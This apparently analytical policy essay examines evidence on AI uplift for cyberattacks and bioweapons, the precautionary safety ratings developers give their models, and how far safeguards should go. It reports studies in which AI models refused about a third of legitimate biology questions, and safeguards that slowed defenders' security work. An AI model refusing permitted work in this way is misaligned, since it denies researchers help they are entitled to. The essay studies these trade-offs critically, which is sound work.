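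The result went out of date almost as soon as RAND published it. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to AI agents using Anthropic's models from early 2026. The agents solved every one in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck. People in the original trial had eight hours and an AI chatbot, and almost none completed the harder challenges.

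This test had no comparison group, but an attacker can let an agent do computer work, so a novice using the agent could achieve about as much as it does with simple prompts. In the earlier trial, people without an agent did badly on the same tasks. Together, the two studies are good evidence of very large novice uplift on these challenges, though they were run separately.

The size of the effect on real attacks is less certain. The challenges used vulnerable systems that nobody was defending. At least one agent also saved time by building on progress that another model had left. Sperisen and colleagues think challenges like these are close to saturation and want future tests to include active defenders. Such tests would be expensive, and their results would depend on how good the defenders were.

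The NeuroGrid hacking contest provides a larger but less reliable comparison. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. Teams apparently chose whether to enter as AI-assisted or human-only, so the AI-assisted teams may have been more serious competitors to begin with.

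Accounts of the contest disagree about who benefited. Help Net Security found the largest advantage in solve rates among lower-ranked teams, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) described large gains for experienced groups and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. Part of the problem is that a team's rank reflects its performance in the contest, including any help from AI. Organisers could avoid this by testing everyone's skill first and then assigning AI access at random.

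### Misuse records and attack counts

Anthropic's September 2026 publication on misuse, which also contains the five biological cases, defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it. It looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, which are sensible things to measure. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

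Measuring uplift requires comparing attackers who use AI with similar attackers who don't, and Anthropic's records cover only the first group. In one case, criminals went from first access to stealing data in bulk within hours, which is evidence of uplift only if similar criminals without AI usually take longer. Anthropic argues that several of the campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement of what attackers can do without AI, though investigators who follow attackers for a living are well placed to give it.

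Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts covers only people who used Claude and whom Anthropic caught, so it can't show how well they would have done without the model, or how they differ from attackers who use no AI or avoid detection. A more informative study would match attacks with and without AI by type of attacker and victim, then compare how long the attacks took and how much damage they did.

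The cases also give uneven support to Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. Its examples include a politically motivated hacker, financially motivated criminals and a state espionage operator. The espionage case may instead be evidence that AI lets a capable attacker do more.

None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, so the records don't show what attackers could do with the kind of model that AISI tested. Anthropic says its safeguards reduced these models' ability to do harmful cyber work, though it could also have missed some misuse.

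National counts of attacks don't rely on one company's customers. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were releasing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still seen no increase in exploitation to match the surge in flaws found.

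Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. This could mean that AI was causing more attacks, or that attackers who were already active had adopted AI. If 1,000 attacks happen every month and the share using AI goes from 10% to 30%, the number of AI-assisted attacks triples while the total stays the same. The announcement is good evidence that attackers find AI useful, but the total number of attacks and the damage they do would be better measures of uplift.

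The details also support a narrower reading than the headline. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new. The agency still saw real uplift, because AI tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run. The tools were also noisy and easy to detect, which makes attacks that use them more likely to be counted. The count may therefore overstate AI's share of all attacks now and miss more AI-driven attacks later if attackers learn to use the tools quietly.

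### The November 2026 outages

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported that they drew attention to AI, but that the government and the companies had no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by a cyberattack.

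A cluster of outages like this is more likely to be a coincidence than it looks. Suppose outages this prominent happen independently, about once a week on average. The chance of five or more in a given week is about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%. The second figure is the right one because people noticed this week because of its outages. The rate is invented, and a lower one would make the cluster more surprising. Even then, the cluster wouldn't point to an attack over some other shared cause.

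AI may have contributed to the outages without an attack, because organisations are hurrying to install patches for flaws that AI has found, and hurried changes can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the National Security Agency's outage. We would therefore expect more outages whether attackers or defenders were using AI successfully. Comparing outages per update before and after the surge in patching would help show whether hurried updates are to blame, but investigators would still have to examine each failure for signs of an intruder.

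## What should developers and governments do when danger cannot be ruled out?

A developer with a finished model usually has a few weeks to decide whether to release it and which safeguards to add, often without knowing whether it is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards when they could not rule out danger. This is often the right decision, but "cannot rule out" describes only the evidence. A good decision also depends on how much harm the safeguards would prevent and what drawbacks they would have.

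### How "cannot rule out" became a trigger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold or if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it, so a lack of evidence also leads to stronger safeguards.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. The protections included filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related content and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* acknowledges that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these protections. Anthropic wanted to practise using them before they became essential, and kept the option of removing them if it later concluded that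 the model was below the threshold for requiring them.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. This was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to be cautious. OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5. In September 2026, it still called the High rating for GPT-6 Astra precautionary.

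Astra's rating rests partly on a worst-case assumption. One of the three laboratory-knowledge scores that exceeded OpenAI's marks did so only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. On a 60-question test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, Astra scored 63%, below the mark of 80%. Counting the questions it refused or only partly answered as correct raised the score to 90%. OpenAI describes the adjusted figure as a conservative upper bound, which is sensible because Astra got 38 of the other 44 questions right and needed only ten of the remaining 16 to reach 80%. Readers should still know that the higher score gives Astra credit for questions it did not fully answer.

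The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* calls the "rule-in for High" clear, which is a firmer view than OpenAI's. The disagreement makes little practical difference because OpenAI applies the High safeguards either way.

OpenAI resolved its doubts about cyber much faster. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before from a few days of preliminary results. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the threshold. By then, in tests run by experts, it had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks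 from them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models, released in November, are also rated Critical for cyber.

The uncertainty lasted 25 days in cyber, where testers could run the attacks. In biology, where they can't, it had lasted about fourteen months by the time OpenAI released Astra. A precaution intended to be temporary can become permanent if no feasible test could resolve the uncertainty that prompted it.

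### Anthropic's different answers for novices and experts

Anthropic seems to have contradicted itself about its 2025 models. That year, it said it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. In September 2026, it wrote that tests of Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had clearly shown them to be "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research.

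Both statements can be true because they refer to different thresholds. A model that explains standard laboratory techniques might help a beginner a great deal but add nothing for a specialist who has used them for years. Anthropic also made this distinction when it activated the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 and ruled out the need for anything stronger.

| Model | Help for people with basic training | Replacing or assisting experts |
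|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Not ruled out | Ruled out |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Treated as present | Judged below the threshold, with much less confidence than for earlier models |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Judged present | Judged below the threshold, with some uncertainty |

As models have improved, the uncertainty about uplift has moved from novices to experts. Anthropic says it can no longer give the assurance about sophisticated users that it gave for the 2025 models. It therefore launched Claude Fable 5 with limits on a much wider range of biology questions, although it judged that the underlying model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for models that can replace rare experts.

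### Precautions reported as proof

Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model is above a threshold. They could accurately say either that they can't rule this out or that the model is probably below the threshold. The first statement sounds alarming and the second reassuring, though both are based on the same evidence.

Some news coverage of ChatGPT agent reported a precaution as a finding. The headline of Nolan's (2025) Fortune story, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, presents the ability as a fact. The story reports, however, that OpenAI safety researcher Keren Gu said the company had no definitive evidence of it. It also says the High rating means that the model can meaningfully assist novices, but that is the threshold's definition, not OpenAI's finding. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror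 risk* (2025) also states the risk as a fact in its headline, but its first sentence says only that the model "might" raise the risk. Perrigo's Time report on Opus 4, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, was more careful and opened by saying that the company's newest models "might be capable" of helping would-be terrorists.

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, added to the confusion. Nolan quotes him as saying both that "the risk is very real" and that the company couldn't say for sure whether the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm. The two remarks are compatible if "risk" means a possibility worth guarding against, but a reader could easily take the first to mean that OpenAI had found the danger.

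A precautionary rating mainly shows how cautious a company is. If OpenAI rated a model High whenever it saw at least a 10% chance that the model could help novices, a High rating would show only that OpenAI's estimate was 10% or more. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published such a threshold. A series of High ratings is also weak evidence that the danger is growing, because each may reflect the same unresolved doubt.

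Exaggerated reports could also discourage precautions. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. A company that expects such a rating to bring headlines about bioweapons has a reason to wait for proof before giving one.

### Missing steps that clear a model

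A worst-case reading can also understate a finding if evaluators count only the worst case as dangerous. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold and OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology both concern expert-level work on new threats. Evaluators need evidence about nearly every step of that work to show that a model has crossed such a threshold, but they can show that it hasn't by finding one step it can't do.

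In a hypothetical example, a dangerous model can do all six steps of a project, and evaluators test each step separately. Each test has a 90% chance of detecting that the model can do that step. If the tests are independent, the chance that the evaluators detect all six abilities is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If they clear any model that appears unable to do a step, they would clear this dangerous model almost half the time.

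Anthropic's evidence on CB-2 is open to this concern. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold, but notes that the human exercises behind this judgement may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that the human comparison group in a computer-only sequence design task had two to ten times the model's resources, and they worry that a larger budget would have raised the model's score. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its judgement on chemical and biological risks, as it had for several other risks.

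A model's failure at one step is still evidence against uplift, sometimes strong evidence. If a model can't judge which of its own ideas would work, a person who can't judge either may get no further with it. But the finding applies only to people who can't fill the gap themselves. An organised group might already have someone who can do that step, and need help with the other five. This is why Anthropic could place Mythos 5 below CB-2 and still worry about how much an unsafeguarded version would help well-resourced attackers.

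### Warning levels below the threshold

In June 2026, the Mythos 5 decision prompted an argument that developers need warning levels between the existing thresholds. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards even though it judged that the model hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold, so the threshold didn't determine its response. Another company, or Anthropic under more commercial pressure, could look at similar evidence and do nothing without breaking its own rules.

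The proposal would keep thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add levels based on how much a model eases particular bottlenecks. Evaluators would measure observable results, such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial or how often an expert has to correct the model. Developers would commit in advance to responding to specified results. A model that halved the time specialists needed for a harmless design task might require a response, even if it still failed at another step. The developer would then have to justify not acting, and outsiders could check whether it had kept its commitment.

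This might not work well, for several reasons. Making a step easier matters only if that step was holding people back. If a project needs two months of design and ten months of laboratory work, halving the design time saves only one month in twelve. Warning levels could also go out of date quickly. In 2025, o3 would have triggered a level set at expert performance on the Virology Capabilities Test, as would most leading models since, so that level would no longer help developers decide anything. More triggers mean more false alarms. With four independent triggers, each with a 10% chance of going off for a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. Developers would also have a reason to choose tests on which their models were unlikely to trigger a warning.

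These objections are much weaker if a warning can bring a lighter response, such as outside review, a larger trial or closer monitoring of certain accounts, than if every warning brings severe restrictions. Committing to such a response in advance would make it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result, without treating the result as proof of danger. The proposal doesn't specify the levels, which specialists would have to set for each bottleneck.

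### A rule for choosing safeguards

A developer doesn't need to know whether a model is dangerous to decide whether a safeguard is worthwhile. It should add the safeguard if:

probability that the model is dangerous × loss the safeguard would prevent if it is > cost of the safeguard

Dividing the cost by the preventable loss gives the break-even probability. The safeguard is worthwhile if the probability of danger is higher than that.

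The figures in this example are invented. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model gives novices real uplift. If it does, releasing it without a filter would cause an average of 1,000 extra deaths a year, and a filter would prevent half of them. (For comparison, Righetti's main AI scenario implies about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year.) The developer values preventing a death at $10 million, so the filter would prevent a loss of $5 billion a year if the model is dangerous. Running the filter and blocking some legitimate research would cost $100 million a year.

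The expected benefit is 10% of $5 billion, or $500 million a year, so the developer should use the filter. The break-even probability is 2%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Probability of danger | Loss prevented if dangerous | Cost | Break-even probability | Use the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | $5 billion | $100 million | 2% | Yes |
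| Danger is less likely | 1% | $5 billion | $100 million | 2% | No |
| Most attackers switch to another model, so the filter prevents only 2% of the deaths | 10% | $200 million | $100 million | 50% | No |
| The filter blocks far more legitimate research | 10% | $5 billion | $1 billion | 20% | No |

The decision reverses in the last two rows without any new evidence about whether the model is dangerous. Developers publish a lot about their models' capabilities, but much less about how well a safeguard stops attackers or how much it hinders legitimate users.

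The rule also shows when another test is worth running. In the original example, the easy test described earlier could not change the decision, because even if the model failed it, the probability of danger would be 3%, still above the break-even point. If the model failed the sharp test, the probability would fall to 0.6%, which would justify removing the filter, so that test could be worth a lot of money.

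The loss used in the rule should be an average that allows for how few people would attempt an attack and how many of them would fail. It is easy to enter the worst imaginable outcome instead. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, for example, would cost $25 trillion at the same value per death. If the developer assumed that a dangerous model would certainly cause one and that the filter would certainly prevent it, the break-even probability would be one in 250,000. No test of a model can establish a probability that low, so almost any safeguard would seem justified for almost any model.

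The filter could also cause deaths by slowing medical research. At the same value per life, 50 more deaths a year would cancel the entire expected benefit in the original example.

### The cost of refusing legitimate biology

Refusals of legitimate questions are the easiest of these drawbacks to measure. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested several commercial models on legitimate biology questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. The questions came from a set designed to detect excessive refusals, so the rates in everyday research are probably lower.

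The refusals were selective. In another of Mahato's tests, a Claude Opus model refused dual-use questions 55 percentage points more often than harmless questions on the same topics. But a selective safeguard may still block many harmless questions. On 104 further pairs of questions, two versions of a safeguard built around Opus again stopped more of the risky questions than the harmless ones. Mahato could not show that either version stopped fewer than 20% of the harmless ones, the limit set in advance, because the upper confidence bounds were 51.8% and 40.9%.

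Mahato did not measure whether any of these safeguards reduced biological risk and does not claim that they did. A refusal may have little effect on a scientist who can ask another good model, but it also gives less protection because an attacker can do the same. The chikungunya platform described earlier automatically sent refused requests to a competitor's model.

Claude Fable 5 has a milder restriction. When a filter detects a restricted subject, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. The filters cover biology, cyber capabilities and the development of advanced AI models. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes the range of biology questions affected as "(sometimes comically) broad". He also reports that users are now always told when the switch happens, so they at least know they aren't getting Fable 5's best answer.

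When Fable 5 passes a biologist's question down to Opus 4.8, the biologist gets a weaker answer. The difference is small for a routine question but could be large for a difficult one. The biologist loses more if Opus 4.8 also refuses. Mahato's results suggest that this could happen fairly often, though nobody appears to have measured it on questions that Fable 5 passes down.

Cyber safeguards have similar drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including security work by defenders and long tasks unrelated to security. Delaying defenders can itself be harmful, because they are racing attackers to find the same flaws.

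### Trusted access

Developers can reduce these drawbacks by giving vetted people more capable models or fewer restrictions. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to individuals and organisations it has vetted, while the public gets Fable 5.1, which has stronger biological safeguards. OpenAI gave Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first and planned to expand access for defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards for a life-science model published in October.

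A reviewer vetting an applicant can check their publications, employer, funding and laboratory approvals, information a filter doesn't have when someone asks how a virus evades immunity. Koblentz wanted much of the same information to judge Anthropic's five cases. Vetting also lets a developer help approved scientists while keeping strict filters for everyone else.

In a hypothetical pool of a million applicants, 100 are dangerous. If vetting approves 90% of the legitimate applicants and 20% of the dangerous ones, about 900,000 legitimate users and 20 dangerous ones get full access. That is safer than admitting everyone, which would give all 100 dangerous applicants access, but less safe than admitting nobody. The outcome depends on how well reviewers recognise dangerous applicants, and neither company appears to have published data on this.

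Trained people with good credentials are also the hardest to screen. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters case, would probably have passed most checks. Many scientists in a programme like Biopreparat could have passed without lying, because they believed their work was peaceful. Developers would therefore have to keep monitoring users after vetting them, which many laboratories may resist because monitoring exposes unpublished work.

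Another weakness is that approved users could share or sell their access, just as intermediaries sold Claude to people in blocked countries. Tying access to a particular institution and device makes it harder to pass on, but also makes the programme slower to join.

Vetting is a greater burden for a student, a small company or a laboratory in a poor country than for a large university, which can complete the paperwork more easily. It also lets a private company decide which scientists get the best tools, usually with no outside appeal. Governments could reduce both problems by recognising existing laboratory licences as evidence and by funding an independent body to review applications.

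Trusted access, which limits a capability to vetted users, is probably the best available compromise for the most advanced biological help, which the public rarely needs but some researchers need badly. It is less suitable for ordinary biology, where vetting would burden a very large number of harmless users. Developers could let others judge how well it works by publishing how many applicants they reject, how long approval takes and how often they later remove someone for misuse.

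### Regular trials and reversible releases

Stronger evidence about uplift usually arrives after a model's release. SecureBio, for example, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Those eighteen days were enough to run written tests and find a weakness in the safeguards, but a laboratory trial like Active Site's takes months.

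In a post for METR, Righetti proposes running in-depth randomised trials about twice a year, independently of model release dates. Each trial would test several models, and its results would help researchers interpret the cheaper tests that developers run on every new model. Righetti presents this as a personal view, not METR's policy.

The proposal applies only where a developer can meaningfully reverse a release. If a trial finds that a closed model needs stronger safeguards, the developer can add them for all users. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Righetti accepts that this reasoning fails when a release can't be reversed, when the possible harm between trials is too great, or when the next trial is too far away.

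Open-weight models fail the condition most clearly, because the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Developers therefore need stronger evidence before releasing one, such as results from tests like those OpenAI ran on a version of gpt-oss that it had deliberately trained to be dangerous. Even a closed release is only partly reversible, since new safeguards can't undo help that someone has already received.

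Being able to reverse a decision also doesn't justify releasing a model without safeguards while waiting for a trial. In the earlier example, six months without the filter would save $50 million but cause an expected loss of $250 million. The developer should release the model with the filter and relax it if the trial results are reassuring. Righetti similarly wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters can take months to develop.

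Righetti thinks trials are held back more by a shortage of skilled people to run them than by money. Active Site's trial cost about as much as some leading biology benchmarks, and adding another model to a planned trial is fairly cheap. Several companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials. Righetti also wants researchers to pilot studies of expert uplift now, although it is harder to recruit teams of specialists and to define success in original research. Those studies matter most for Anthropic's current uncertainty, which is about expert uplift.

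Twice-yearly trials would still need enough participants to detect an effect worth acting on. If each had as little statistical power as the first, developers could collect several null results and mistake them for proof of safety.

### What the law requires developers to show

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to asking developers to rule danger out. Developers can voluntarily sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. Signatories commit to assessing risks that include chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, using state-of-the-art tests and making a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities. They must define levels of risk in advance, decide whether the risk is acceptable while allowing a margin for uncertainty, and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office.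 They also generally need independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a similar model has already been shown to be safe.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Such risks include giving expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons. When they release a new model, developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but lets developers choose their own thresholds and tests.

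New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's law. Incident reports could eventually improve the evidence on real use, but they arrive only after something has gone wrong.

None of the three specifies a comparison baseline, a minimum statistical power, or a probability of danger at which a developer must act. A developer could comply with either state law by publishing a null result from ten people, as long as it described the study honestly. Fixed numbers in a statute would soon be out of date, so regulators could instead require developers to disclose what the comparison group had access to, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, and the result that would have changed the developer's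 decision.
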